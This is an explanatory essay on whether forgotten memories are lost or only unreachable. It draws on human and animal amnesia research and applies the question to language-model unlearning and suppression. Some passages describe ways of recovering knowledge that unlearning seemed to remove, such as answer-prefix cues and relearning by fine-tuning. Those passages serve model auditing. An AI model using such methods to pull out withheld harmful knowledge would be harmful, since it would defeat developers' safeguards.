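# Storage Failure and Access Failure in Models That Appear to Have Forgotten

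## What it means for a memory to be stored but out of reach

Forgetting is the failure to produce something one used to know. A person who cannot recall an acquaintance's name may have lost it for good, or may still have it and remember it an hour later. At the moment of failure, nobody can tell which. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied the difference for more than a century, mostly in people with amnesia. The same question now comes up for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers sometimes try to make a trained model forget something, but a model that stops giving an answer may still contain it.

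In the classic demonstration, *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played recorded word lists to high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed the answers of 929 of them. Each list contained category names, each followed by one, two or four words from that category, such as "crimes" followed by "treason" and "theft". The students had to remember the words but not the category names. Straight afterwards, half of each class got a booklet of blank numbered lines, and the other half got a booklet that also showed the category names. The gap was widest for a list of 48 words from 48 different categories. Students with only blank lines recalled about 16 words, while those who also had the category names recalled about 35, or 126% more.

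Both groups were treated the same until they opened their booklets, so on average their memories held the same material at that point. The students with blank lines must therefore have had many more words in memory than they wrote down. When Tulving and Pearlstone then gave these students the category names too, their scores rose on all but one of the nine lists, though never to the level of the students who had the names from the start. The psychologists drew no conclusion from the remaining gap, because a first attempt at recall may itself change what is in memory.

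A student who sees the category name "crimes" might guess "theft" without remembering it. To check for this, Tulving and Pearlstone used published norms for how often people produce each word when they hear only its category, which averaged 6.5%. In the list where the category names made the smallest reliable difference, students given the names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Lucky guesses should have made about 0.16 of those words correct, but the actual gain was 1.7 correct words.

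Tulving and Pearlstone called a memory *available* if it is in storage, and *accessible* if a person can retrieve it under given conditions. Accessibility depends on the cues as well as on availability, so nobody can tell from a low score how much is available. According to Koriat (2000), memory holds far more than anyone can retrieve at a given moment. One piece of evidence is another experiment by Tulving, in which people studied a list once and then tried to recall it three times in a row. Only about half of the words came up all three times.

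### Storage failure, access failure and suppression

A *storage failure* occurs when the system no longer holds the information, so no cue or intervention can recover it without supplying it again. In an *access failure*, the information is still stored, but the cues in use do not retrieve it. The students given blank lines had an access failure for about 20 words. Storage failure can also be partial. *State-Dependent Memory*, a review of memory and its disorders, describes memories that have degraded to fragments.

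*Suppression* is a change that stops a model from expressing information it still holds. It is one cause of access failure. A poor cue can also cause access failure, without any change to the model.

Both kinds of failure differ from a failure to encode, in which the information never got in. A student who coughed through the word "treason" and missed it never stored it. On any later test this looks exactly like a storage failure, and only evidence that the item was once stored can separate the two. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving got that evidence by having sixteen people learn 48 word pairs until they had twice got every pair right. When they were later shown the second words of the pairs, they failed to identify about 10% of them as words they had learned. Poor encoding cannot explain those misses. Tulving's explanation was that a word's partner can be a better cue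 for it than the word itself, so even showing people the item itself does not measure everything they have stored.

Miller and Matzel, in *Retrieval failure versus memory loss in experimental amnesia*, blame unclear definitions for part of a forty-year dispute about amnesia. Squire (2006) takes the opposite side in *Lost forever or temporarily misplaced?* but also finds "storage" and "retrieval" ambiguous. In a typical case, an animal given a drug around the time of learning remembers normally for a short while but has forgotten by the next day. Many researchers conclude that the drug blocked consolidation, the process that makes a fresh memory last. If they are right, this is a storage failure on the definitions above, because the animal did hold the information for a time. Usage differs again in work on language models, where "encoded" often just means that the model's parameters contain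 the fact, whatever happened during learning.

Whether a memory has been destroyed or is only inaccessible can have important practical consequences. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting*, a study that favours storage loss as the explanation for ordinary human forgetting, gives the example of Alzheimer's disease. If the disease destroys memories, drugs that clear amyloid deposits from the brain can halt the decline but will not restore what was lost. If it blocks access, some of those memories may be recoverable. For language models, the distinction matters partly for legal reasons. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for making models forget, point out that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while suppression may be enough for a developer who only wants to prevent harmful answers.

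### What holds a memory in a brain, and what in a model

The zoologist Richard Semon introduced the word *engram* in 1904 for the lasting physical change that carries a memory. *Engram cells* are the neurons that undergo this change. In *Memory engrams*, Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020) count neurons as engram cells only if the experience activates them, it changes them physically or chemically, and encountering part of the experience again reactivates them, producing recall. *Dynamic memory engrams* (2025) uses "engram" for the groups of neurons themselves, rather than the change in them.

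On Josselyn and Tonegawa's account, an engram provides the physical conditions for a memory, but a cue has to reactivate it before the memory emerges. This allows for a kind of access failure in the brain called a *silent engram*, which direct stimulation can reactivate but natural cues cannot. Researchers have found silent engrams in amnesic mice by using light to activate the cells that were active during learning.

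A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It turns each piece into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, each of which transforms them. The numbers that determine these transformations are the *weights*. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same whatever a user types. A *hidden state* is the vector that the model computes at a given layer while it processes a text, and the model computes new hidden states for every text. So anything a model has kept from training is stored in its weights, and its hidden states show what those weights produce in response to a particular cue. The weights are loosely like the lasting strengths of connections in a brain, and the hidden states are like the temporary firing of its neurons.

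Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, give a piece of algebra that shows how access can fail in such a system. The simplest kind of layer multiplies an input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Training adds a small correction to the matrix at each step, so that after $N$ steps

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n^\top e_n,$$

where $W_0$ is the starting matrix, $x_n$ the input at step $n$ and $e_n$ the error signal at that step. For a new input $x$ the layer's output is then

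$$xW = xW_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N} (x \cdot x_n)\, e_n.$$

Each past correction contributes to the output in proportion to $x \cdot x_n$, which measures how well the new input matches the old one, so the new input acts as a cue. If it doesn't resemble the inputs from the relevant training steps, their corrections contribute almost nothing, although they are still part of the matrix.

Gershman and colleagues conclude that such layers never forget their training inputs and only lose access to them, perhaps temporarily. That seems too strong. The sum includes every correction made to the matrix, but the model stores only the total. Two corrections that cancel leave no trace in that total, and a matrix of fixed size cannot keep an unlimited number of corrections distinct. Given this algebra, access failure is unsurprising, but storage failure is still possible.

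### Three ways a model comes to look forgetful

The narrowest way is *model editing*, which changes a few weights so that the model gives a different answer about one fact, such as which country a city is in.

*Unlearning* is further training, or another change to the weights, meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. The *forget set* is the data or facts to be removed, and the *retain set* is what should stay. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training objective on the forget set, which makes the model less likely to produce that text. Since this tends to damage the model's other abilities, developers often add ordinary training on the retain set. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know", or train it on wrong answers. Ren and colleagues class these other methods as attempts at suppression and gradient ascent as an attempt at removal, but they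 also review findings that many methods intended to remove knowledge behave like suppression in practice.

The standard of success for unlearning is a *reference model*, one that developers train without the forget set. Ren and colleagues write the goal as

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*),$$

where $p^*$ stands for the outputs of the reference model, $p_u$ for those of the unlearned model, and $D$ for some measure of the distance between them. The formula compares outputs only. A model that still held the whole forget set and never let any of it out would satisfy the formula as well as a model that had lost it.

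Training a reference model from scratch is often far too expensive for today's largest systems. There is also a conceptual problem, which Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) describe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Developers can delete a picture of Spiderman from a training set, but a model that never saw that picture may still draw something very like Spiderman, because it generalises from the rest of its training data. A reference model therefore shows what a system can do without the forget set, which may include some of what developers wanted it to forget.

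Finally, a model can stop answering questions it used to answer after a developer trains it on new material, even though nobody was trying to remove those answers. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting. Bogen and colleagues place it on a spectrum with deliberate unlearning, and an auditor who sees only the finished model may not know which of the two occurred.

### The recovery argument

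Take a mouse that got a shock to its feet in a particular cage. Back in that cage it freezes, the usual sign in the laboratory that a rodent remembers the shock. Later, perhaps after a drug, the same mouse walks around the cage as if nothing had ever happened there. Now take a model that used to answer "France" when someone asked which country Lyon is in, and that no longer does so after a round of unlearning. In each case a researcher intervenes, and the old response comes back. Whether the memory was there all along depends on four premises:

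1. The behaviour returns after an intervention.
2. The intervention did not itself carry the information.
3. The system did not learn the information afresh.
4. What returned is specific to the lost item and is not just a good guess.

If all four premises are true, the system already held the information before the intervention, because the information could not have come from anywhere else. This is the *recovery argument*, and most disputes about it concern whether one of the last three premises is true.

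Researchers have often stopped at premise 1. In *Unraveling the impenetrable nature of amnesia*, the introduction to a special journal issue, Nader (2006) complained that the field was treating a recovery of performance as a recovery of memory. Even performance needs a standard, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes say "France" by chance. To test which facts language models hold, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, draw eight responses to each question and count it as passed only if more than half of the gradable responses are right.

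Premise 2 fails if the prompt mentions France, or if the experimenter shocks the mouse again in the same cage. Subtler leaks are harder to rule out. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) give a model the first token of the right answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) and let it continue. They leave questions with one-token answers out of their main results, because the cue would be the whole answer. The cue can also give away a longer answer, since someone who learns that a country starts with "Fra" can guess the rest while remembering almost nothing about Lyon. Sok and colleagues therefore call the errors that the cue corrects "cue-recoverable", and they use separate tests to find out whether the model held the fact.

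The worry behind premise 3 is an old one in animal research. *How the Brain Retrieves Forgotten Memories* (2004) says it is a major challenge to tell whether an animal has recovered a lost memory or simply learned the task again. An animal may also do some of both. *The computational nature of memory modification* explains that a drug may weaken a memory without erasing it, and a little new learning can then add to what remains and restore the behaviour. The corresponding test for models is *relearning*, a short round of extra training (fine-tuning) to see whether the forgotten knowledge returns. The result has to be compared with a reference model's. If that model learns Lyon's country just as fast from the same fine-tuning, the speed is no evidence that the unlearned model had kept anything.

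Lyon is a poor test item because of premise 4. The name looks French, and a model trained on text about the city's river, food or football club can work out the country even if the statement never appeared in its training data. Calderon and colleagues switch off step-by-step reasoning when they test whether a model holds a fact, because reasoning can reach a right answer from other facts. The birthplace of an invented author is a better item, since nothing else in the training data points to it. Recovery must also be specific to the fact being tested. A model that now puts every city in France has not recovered a fact about Lyon, and a mouse that freezes in every cage may be frightened for reasons unrelated to the first cage.

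### Why a failed recovery proves so little

Storage failure is a claim about every possible cue and intervention, namely that none of them will bring the information back. One sound recovery is enough to refute it. A failed recovery shows only that one intervention did not work, and the next might. Calderon and colleagues build this asymmetry into their definitions. A model counts as holding a fact $f$ if

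$$\exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f : \; g(q) > 0.5,$$

that is, if there is at least one test $q$, in a set $\mathcal{E}_f$ of tests that recreate the context in which the model probably first met the fact, on which its share of right answers $g(q)$ is above one half. A single success suffices. They also allow that a fact which fails all these tests may be in the model anyway.

Amnesia researchers encountered the asymmetry long ago. *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* quotes an early discussion that considers whether the record has been erased or still exists but cannot be revived, and concludes, "We are not in a position to decide between these two hypotheses." When Nader invited contributions to the 2006 special issue, he asked believers in retrieval failure whether their view could be falsified, and believers in storage failure whether anyone could prove a memory absent. A footnote to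 *Fading in* (2006), a review from the same issue, explains that Nader stayed agnostic because the choice was between "a view that cannot be proven and one that cannot be refuted."

*Rethinking Memory Impairments* (2025) concludes from a review of the literature that the right cues can reverse most if not all experimental amnesias, and Gershman and colleagues write that no decisive evidence shows that stored information is ever permanently lost. The recoveries behind these claims are evidence to the extent that they meet the four premises. The lack of decisive evidence for permanent loss counts for less, because failed attempts at recovery could not have provided it, however many memories had been lost.

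Evidence for loss has to come from somewhere else. Squire looks for it in studies that monitor neurons and synapses while an animal remembers or forgets, and finds support there for the view that memory impairment is a failure of storage. With a model, an auditor can at least test whether the recovery method is able to succeed. Suppose a technique recovers "France" from a second model, which a developer trained to withhold the answer without removing it, but recovers nothing from the unlearned model. That failure is some evidence that the fact is gone, but it doesn't prove it, since the two models may hide the answer in different ways. If the technique has never recovered anything from any model, its failure to recover the fact about Lyon is not evidence of loss.

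## Behavioural signs of lost and of unreachable memories

Before neuroscientists could label the cells involved in a memory, they had to judge from behaviour alone whether the memory was lost or unreachable. They argued mostly about what it means when a reminder brings a memory back.

### Amnesia and reminders in the laboratory

A rat steps from one compartment of a box into another and gets a shock to its feet. The next day, a normal rat stays in the first compartment. But if an experimenter passes a current strong enough to cause a seizure through the rat's brain right after the foot shock, the rat usually steps through again as if the foot shock had never happened. This is *experimental amnesia*. Early experiments usually used this seizure treatment, called electroconvulsive shock. Later ones often used drugs such as anisomycin, which temporarily stops cells from making new proteins.

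Researchers who thought that the treatment had interrupted consolidation relied mainly on timing. In many experiments, a treatment just after training did more harm than the same treatment later. If the treatment only made rats worse at remembering, a dose closer to the test should do more harm. Much biology depends on this interpretation. According to Nader's *Unraveling the impenetrable nature of amnesia*, researchers added a drug's target to their list of molecules that store memories whenever the drug spared short-term memory but impaired long-term memory.

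But the missing memories sometimes came back. A *reminder* before the test could restore the behaviour. Some reminders repeated part of the training, such as a return to the training box or an extra trial. Others were less closely related to it, such as a foot shock given regardless of what the rat did, or a drug that altered the rat's internal state.

### The objection that reminders teach

In *Retrograde Amnesia: Storage Failure versus Retrieval Failure* (1974), Gold and King objected that a reminder may add just enough new learning to a weakened memory to restore the behaviour. Suppose a rat stays put only if its memory of the shock has a strength of at least 10. Training brings it to 12, electroconvulsive shock cuts it to 7, and the reminder adds 4. The rat fails the test before the reminder and passes the one after it, although nothing blocked its access to the memory.

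One control is to give the same reminder to rats that never had the lesson. Those rats would reach a strength of only 4, so they would step through whether or not the reminder had taught them something. This control can show that the amnesic rats had kept something from training, but not whether their memory was weakened or was intact but unreachable.

Schneider, Tyler and Jinich (1974), in *Recovery From Retrograde Amnesia*, tested the objection that recovery is new learning, using rats with amnesia from electroconvulsive shock. The memory returned when they tested the rats repeatedly, but not when they changed the tests so that the rats could learn less from them. In one version they altered the cues in the apparatus, and in another they confined the rats there on the first trial until their fear died away. Schneider and colleagues concluded that recovery was a learning process. Their result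 fits that view, but the same changes would also have made the tests worse reminders. A box with different cues is a poor reminder of the old box, and a rat that has learned that the box is now safe has less reason to act on an old memory of danger.

In reply, *Implications of recovery from experimental amnesia* (1974) reviews the data on reminders that did not depend on the animal's behaviour and concludes that retrieval failure is the more plausible explanation. It adds that both explanations need a mechanism that stores information within seconds or less, because a treatment given almost immediately after the lesson can leave a weak memory, or an intact but blocked one, only if some storage has already happened.

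The amnesic treatment can itself act as a reminder. According to *Rehebbilitating Memory*, a commentary on engram research, another dose of a protein-synthesis inhibitor shortly before the test can bring back a memory that the first dose seemed to have removed. This is difficult to explain on Gold and King's account, because the drug contains no information about the box and, on the consolidation view, should hinder lasting new learning. The commentary attributes this recovery to state-dependency. A memory is still malleable just after training, so the drugged state becomes part of it and later serves as a cue.

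Even so, this kind of recovery is not very specific evidence of memory. Doing nothing counts as remembering, so a rat that is sluggish from a drug, or generally frightened after a foot shock, will pass the test.

Some amnesias fade without a deliberate reminder. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes an experiment in which rats received anisomycin in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, just after experimenters had reactivated a fear memory. The rats showed less fear a day later, but the fear had returned when they were tested after six days. The paper assumes that the memory was weakened and attributes the return of fear to the passage of time. In its account, the rat has to infer whether the test resembles the original training or the more recent session without a shock. As time passes, the original training becomes a relatively more likely match, and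 what is left of the memory affects behaviour again.

### A reminder that gave the wrong answer

Livia de Hoz, Stephen Martin and Richard Morris tried to get around these problems in *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* (2004). They trained 73 rats to find a platform hidden just below the surface of cloudy water in a circular pool two metres across. Each rat's platform stayed in one place, in either the north-east or south-west quadrant, while the starting point varied. By the end of forty trials over four days, 69 of the rats were reaching it within 15 seconds on average.

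A day or two later, the experimenters injected a nerve poison into the hippocampus. In one group they aimed to destroy at least 85% of it. In another they spared roughly the upper third, hoping to weaken the memory without erasing it. After exclusions, 19 rats had complete lesions, 18 had partial lesions and 22 had undergone sham surgery.

Two weeks after training, each rat swam for 60 seconds with no platform. The sham group favoured the correct quadrant, and both lesioned groups searched at chance. The platform then rose to just below the surface. Each rat found it, with the experimenter's guidance if necessary, and rested there for 30 seconds. The platform was in its old place for half the rats and in the opposite quadrant for the other half. An hour later, every rat swam again without a platform.

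On the second swim, the rats with partial lesions searched the quadrant where they had trained, whichever platform they had just sat on. Their improvement over the first swim was statistically reliable (p < 0.02), with no detectable difference between the two reminders. A platform in the opposite quadrant could not have taught the rats where the old one was. Anything they did learn from it should have drawn them to that quadrant instead, as it did the sham group, which spent more time there after finding the platform.

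De Hoz and colleagues took these rats to a second pool the next day to check whether one escape could teach them anything. The sham group learned the new location from a single escape, but it had no measurable effect on either group with lesions.

The recovery was specific to one quadrant, and relearning probably doesn't explain it. But only about nine rats with partial lesions got each kind of reminder, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two. The first swim might also have reminded the rats how the task works, enough to make a faint memory of the location usable. De Hoz and colleagues doubt this, because on that first swim the rats already searched at a sensible distance from the wall and climbed onto the platform readily. They claim only that the failure was *at least in part* a failure of retrieval. *How the Brain Retrieves Forgotten Memories*, the journal's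 summary for general readers, goes further and rules out a storage failure. That conclusion is too strong, because the lesions destroyed much of the hippocampus and may have destroyed part of the memory too.

The rats with complete lesions never recovered. Their memory may have been in the destroyed tissue, or it may have been elsewhere in the brain and they needed the hippocampus to reach it or act on it. De Hoz and colleagues leave both possibilities open and cite an experiment on monkeys that makes the second credible. After damage to cells in one part of the hippocampus, the monkeys failed a visual task they had learned before the operation. Experimenters then grafted in new cells of the same type, and the monkeys remembered another task from before the operation, although the grafted cells could not have carried that memory.

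### Retrieval failure as a general account

Miller and Matzel use older, often overlooked data to argue that synapses consolidate a memory within milliseconds. If so, most amnesic treatments come too late to prevent storage, and the amnesia must be at least partly a retrieval problem.

In *Rethinking Memory Impairments*, Alfei, Miller, Ryan and Urcelay propose that a treatment just after training, or just after something has reactivated the memory, causes new learning that interferes with the old. The animal then needs very particular cues to express the original memory. The retrieval camp can use this to answer the argument from timing, because a treatment would do the most harm while the memory is active even if it erased nothing. The account also predicts that the right cue will bring the memory back.

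The strength of the evidence for that prediction depends on how many of the recoveries withstand Gold and King's objection. De Hoz and colleagues needed a misleading platform and a second pool to answer it for one kind of memory, and no number of successful reminders can replace such controls. Later engram experiments reactivated cells with light, partly to avoid using reminders at all.

### The case for loss

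Hardt, Wang and Nader (2009) designed an experiment in which a missing memory should produce a particular behaviour, so the results could contradict the claim that the memory was missing. When they infused anisomycin into the upper part of rats' hippocampus, the results pointed to impaired storage rather than impaired retrieval. The method depends on the assumption that a blocked memory would not produce the same behaviour as a missing one, but it provides better evidence of storage failure than a series of reminders that fail to restore the memory.

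Three years earlier, Nader had co-written *Fading in*, which argues that amnesia can be a retrieval impairment that a reminder overcomes. The two conclusions are compatible, since a drug in one brain region may prevent storage while some other treatment blocks access, and both effects are called "amnesia".

Squire traces the case for storage failure to behavioural studies from the 1970s and 1980s, which had already made loss the dominant explanation. He adds neural recordings from animals with simple nervous systems and from monkeys performing memory tasks. These recordings let a researcher follow a physical change alongside the behaviour. If a connection strengthens when an animal learns and returns to its old strength as the animal forgets, the forgetting coincides with a physical change where the memory seemed to be. A defender of retrieval failure then has to suppose that a second copy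 exists somewhere else, which is harder to believe of an animal with a few thousand neurons than of a monkey.

A blow to the head or a brain operation often disrupts recent memories more than old ones. This pattern, known as Ribot's gradient, suggests that memories consolidate over years and that injury destroys those that have not finished consolidating. General damage to retrieval should affect old and new memories equally, so when certain patients had losses that reached far back and were equally severe across periods, some researchers took this as early evidence of retrieval failure.

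The gradient is less common than textbooks imply. In *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, Ketonis, McClelland and colleagues (2024) collected published results from patients whose amnesia had a definite start, and left out memories from periods when patients already could not form new ones. Among tests that covered several decades of a patient's past, 68% of the data, weighted by number of patients, did not fit the gradient. The results that did fit tended to come from patients with damage to the hippocampus and temporal lobes.

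An earlier analysis found a clear gradient by dividing patients' scores by those of healthy people. Ketonis and colleagues point out that this ratio also rises with the age of the memory if the healthy people get worse. In recall of public events, healthy people's scores fell by 12 percentage points for each decade further back and patients' scores fell by 3, so the gap narrowed although the patients did no better on older events. The patients' result is fragile, since without some extreme scores for the oldest events, their scores rose by 6 points for each decade further back.

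A newer argument for loss comes from ordinary forgetting. In *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* (2025), Xu, Prat and colleagues gave 33 students twelve minutes to learn up to 25 Swahili words and their English meanings. A program estimated each student's speed of forgetting from their errors and response times. The researchers then tried to predict that speed from a seven-minute resting brain scan taken 6 to 12 months earlier, which shows which brain networks rise and fall in activity together.

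The default mode network, a group of brain regions active at rest, helps maintain and retrieve memories. The researchers reasoned that if forgetting is loss, its speed should depend on this network's connections with regions that help store memories, such as sensory areas. If forgetting is retrieval failure, connections with frontal and parietal control regions should matter more. Their statistical method selected eight of 45 connections as the best predictors of forgetting speed. Seven linked the default mode network to storage networks, one was within the default mode network, and none linked it to retrieval networks.

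Predicted and measured speeds correlated at 0.77. When the researchers left out each student in turn and refitted the weights on the others, the correlation fell to 0.59. Even this is probably too high, because they had already used all 33 students to choose the eight connections. They estimated that the probability of selecting only storage connections by chance was below 0.003. If one counts only the seven connections that lead out of the default mode network, and draws seven at random from the 42 candidates, the probability is still only about 0.013.

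The larger problem is that the program's measure of forgetting treats every slow or wrong answer as a sign that the memory is decaying faster. A student whose memories were intact but hard to find would therefore also get a high speed of forgetting. The researchers acknowledge that shallow encoding could explain their results, and that such a small sample may have hidden a contribution from retrieval. Squire's neuron findings are stronger evidence for loss.

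### Patients whose memories come back

Recovery from amnesia can sometimes show, without an experiment, whether a memory was missing from storage or only unreachable. Larner (2025), in *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias*, retells the case of Mr. H., a 55-year-old schoolteacher who became confused in a department store in 1957. He repeatedly asked the same questions and could not remember recent events. By the next day his memory was normal, except for the hours of confusion. The older memories that returned must have been in storage throughout. Nothing from the confused hours returned, and Larner suggests that Mr. H.'s brain never formed engrams of them. A recall test during the episode could not have distinguished the two failures, because he would have recalled neither set of events.

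Help from cues is harder to interpret. Amnesic patients do better on memory tests when they are given part of the answer, and researchers at first took this as a sign of blocked access. They later attributed it to priming, in which an earlier encounter makes a response easier to produce even if the person doesn't recall the encounter. For example, a patient can complete a word correctly without remembering having studied it.

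### Words that fail every time and words that fail now and then

Some patients with brain damage can no longer reliably understand some words. Warrington and Shallice proposed testing the same words repeatedly to tell whether their meanings are lost or access to them is blocked. If a patient fails the same words every time, the meanings of those words are probably lost. If a patient understands "camel" on Monday, fails it on Tuesday and understands it again on Wednesday, the meaning is still stored but the patient cannot always reach it. *From Augustine of Hippo's Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy* finds a forerunner of this distinction in Augustine, who observed that if a name were completely erased from the mind, we would not recognise it as the right one when reminded.

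Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza objected that we can't infer either loss or blocked access from a patient's pattern of failures without a theory of how the mind stores and retrieves meanings. Inferring loss from consistent failure assumes that access problems affect different words at different times. But damage could block access to one particular set of words, and the patient would then fail on those words in every test even though their meanings were intact. Inferring blocked access from varying failure assumes that a stored meaning is either fully present or absent. If damage can weaken a meaning without erasing it, the patient may get the word right on some days and not on others.

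The model of memory that Xu and colleagues used shows how this second case could arise. Each encounter with a word leaves a trace that decays, and the activation $A$ of the memory at time $t$ is

$$A(t) = \log \sum_i (t - t_i)^{-d_i},$$

where $t_i$ is the time of encounter $i$ and $d_i$ is the rate at which its trace decays. The probability of recalling the word is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-A}}.$$

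Xu and colleagues model forgetting as degraded storage. They interpret $d_i$ as the damage to a trace per unit of time, so a fall in $A$ means that storage has deteriorated. Yet at $A = 0$ the person recalls the word on half of all attempts, apparently at random, which is the pattern that Warrington and Shallice attributed to blocked access.

Take three imaginary patients, each tested twice on the same forty words and each expected to get twenty right each time. In the first, twenty meanings are intact and twenty are gone. In the second, all forty are equally faint. In the third, none has gone completely, but twenty are strong and twenty are very faint. If chance on one day is independent of chance on the next, the expected results are:

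| State of the forty words | Right both times | Wrong both times | Right once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 intact, 20 lost | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All with a 50% chance of recall | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 with a 90% chance, 20 with a 10% chance | 16.4 | 16.4 | 7.2 |

The third patient gives the same result on both tests for 82% of the words, and an examiner might well conclude that most of the failed words are lost. More tests would correct this mistake only slowly, since a word with a 10% chance of recall has a 59% chance of failing five tests in a row and a 12% chance of failing twenty. Repeated testing also changes the memories being tested, because in this model every successful recall adds a new trace.

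Guessing causes the opposite error. Suppose the patient has lost the meanings of twenty words and has to match each to one of four pictures. The patient will guess about five correctly each day, mostly different ones from one day to the next. An examiner could mistake this variation for an access problem.

The criterion is still of some use, mainly when a patient's results vary between tests. If a patient gets a word right without guessing and fails it an hour later, complete loss is unlikely to explain the failure, although the store may well be damaged. Failure on every test is much weaker evidence of loss, particularly when each test uses the same cue.

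Repeated failure on the same question is especially weak evidence that a language model has lost a fact. A model that always picks its most likely next token gives the same answer every time, so if it fails once it will keep failing, whether or not its weights contain the fact. If the model samples its answers at random, they will vary, but the variation comes from the sampling and need not indicate damage. An auditor therefore has to change the question to learn anything from repeated failure.

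## Reactivating the cells that hold a memory

A reminder can teach the animal something. Optogenetics, the control of neurons with light, avoids this problem because it bypasses the senses. Experimenters make the neurons that were active during a lesson sensitive to light, then later use light to activate them in a place that looks and smells nothing like the original.

Robins (2018), in *Memory and Optogenetic Intervention*, explains the advantage of reactivating cells with light using Semon's distinction between the engram and *ecphory*, the process that retrieves it. An ordinary memory test depends on both, so a failure could come from either. Robins argues that light lets researchers intervene on the engram without ecphory, which gives them new ways to test theories of forgetting and false memory. The separation is incomplete, though, because light replaces the cue but the rest of the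 brain still has to turn the activity of the engram cells into behaviour.

### Labelling the cells

The usual method relies on *c-Fos*, a gene that neurons switch on when they have been strongly active. The mice carry an extra gene that produces a protein called tTA wherever *c-Fos* is on. Experimenters inject the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, with a virus carrying the gene for channelrhodopsin, a channel that opens under blue light and makes the cell fire. The channelrhodopsin gene works only in cells that contain tTA, and doxycycline, an antibiotic in the mouse's food, keeps it off even in those cells.

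The experimenters therefore take the antibiotic out of the food about a day before the lesson and put it back afterwards. Cells that are active in between make the channel, and light from an implanted optical fibre can later switch them on. Because this period is so long, some cells must be labelled because of other things the mouse did that day, but the method still works in healthy animals. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, lists a study by Liu and colleagues among the field's founding discoveries. In that study, switching on such cells was enough to trigger recall of a fear.

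### Amnesic mice under blue light

In 2015 Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT used this method to find out whether anisomycin destroys a memory. The researchers gave mice foot shocks in one cage, then immediately injected eight of them with anisomycin and ten with salt water. Over the next three days they tested the mice in the shock cage and in a second, quite different cage.

| Time after the shocks | Cage | Light | Salt-water mice | Anisomycin mice |
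|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Shock cage | None | Froze | Froze much less |
| 2 days | Second cage | Off | Did not freeze | Did not freeze |
| 2 days | Second cage | On | Froze | Froze about as much as the salt-water mice |
| 3 days | Shock cage | None | Froze | Froze less |

The session in the second cage lasted twelve minutes, alternating three minutes with the light off and three with it on. The same light had not made either group freeze before the labelling. The groups were so small that the researchers could have missed a moderate difference between them under light, but the amnesic mice clearly responded.

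Channelrhodopsin is a protein, so anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, might have interfered with the labelling. The researchers counted about as many labelled cells after anisomycin as after saline. The dose was still strong enough to reduce the production of Arc, another protein that active neurons make.

Shining light on these cells might also frighten a mouse regardless of what memory the cells held. To check this, the researchers labelled cells in eight mice that explored the cage without getting a shock, and gave four of the mice anisomycin. Light did not make either group freeze.

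In the most informative control, the researchers prevented the memory from being stored by silencing CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus, while the mice were getting their shocks. The dentate gyrus comes before CA1 in the circuit, so its active cells could still be labelled. When the researchers later switched those cells on, the mice did not freeze. This control is the equivalent of a reference model, because it shows the test's outcome when the memory was never stored. In an essay collected in *What is memory?* (Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues, 2016), Pignatelli, Ryan and Tonegawa infer from this result that the path from these cells to fear is not innate and has to form during learning.

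The Tonegawa team also restored the memory with light when they used a different protein-synthesis inhibitor, when they labelled cells in the amygdala (a region important for fear) after pairing shocks with a tone, and when they gave anisomycin after reactivating an established memory.

### What the light supplied

This recovery meets the standards of the recovery argument much better than most recoveries produced by reminders. The mice got no shock during the light session, and they had forgotten again the next day, so relearning is an unlikely explanation. Comparison with the mice that had explored without a shock shows that the freezing depended on what had happened in the cage.

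Premise 2, that the intervention did not itself carry the information, is harder to assess. Blue light contains no information about a cage, but the label contains some, because the experimenters made it during the lesson to record which cells were active. They can use it to find the right cells even if the mouse's own brain no longer can. Freezing under light therefore shows that the path from those cells to fear survived, but the link from the sight and smell of the cage to those cells may still have been lost.

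Another experiment by the same team bears on that link. They labelled cells while mice explored a harmless cage, gave 11 mice anisomycin and 11 salt water, and later shocked all of them somewhere else with the light on. The fear came from these later shocks, so the mice could have kept only a memory of the cage from the first day. Both groups later froze in the harmless cage and not in a different one. Mice that got the same shocks without the light did not freeze in either. The harmless cage must therefore still have activated enough of the labelled cells to make the mice freeze, even in those given anisomycin. It's possible, though, that a given cage tends to activate the same cells even in a mouse that has never been there, in which case the link needn't have been learned.

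### Silent engrams and how weak they are

Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017), in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, named the silent engram and measured how long it lasts. They tested separate groups of 8 to 12 mice two, five and eight days after the shocks. At each point, the anisomycin mice froze as much as the controls in response to light but still failed the ordinary test in the shock cage the next day.

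With the laser at a quarter of its power, the nine control mice froze and the eight amnesic mice did not. The light activated a similar share of the labelled dentate gyrus cells in both groups, but in the amnesic mice fewer labelled cells responded further along the path, in the hippocampal region CA3 and the amygdala. At half power the difference disappeared.

To see how this can happen, suppose (with invented numbers) that a CA3 cell fires if it receives at least 10 units of input, and that each active dentate gyrus cell gives it 2 units in a healthy mouse but only 1 in an amnesic mouse. If weak light activates six dentate gyrus cells, the CA3 cell receives 12 units in the healthy mouse and fires, but receives only 6 in the amnesic mouse and doesn't fire. If strong light activates twelve, the totals are 24 and 12, and the CA3 cell fires in both mice.

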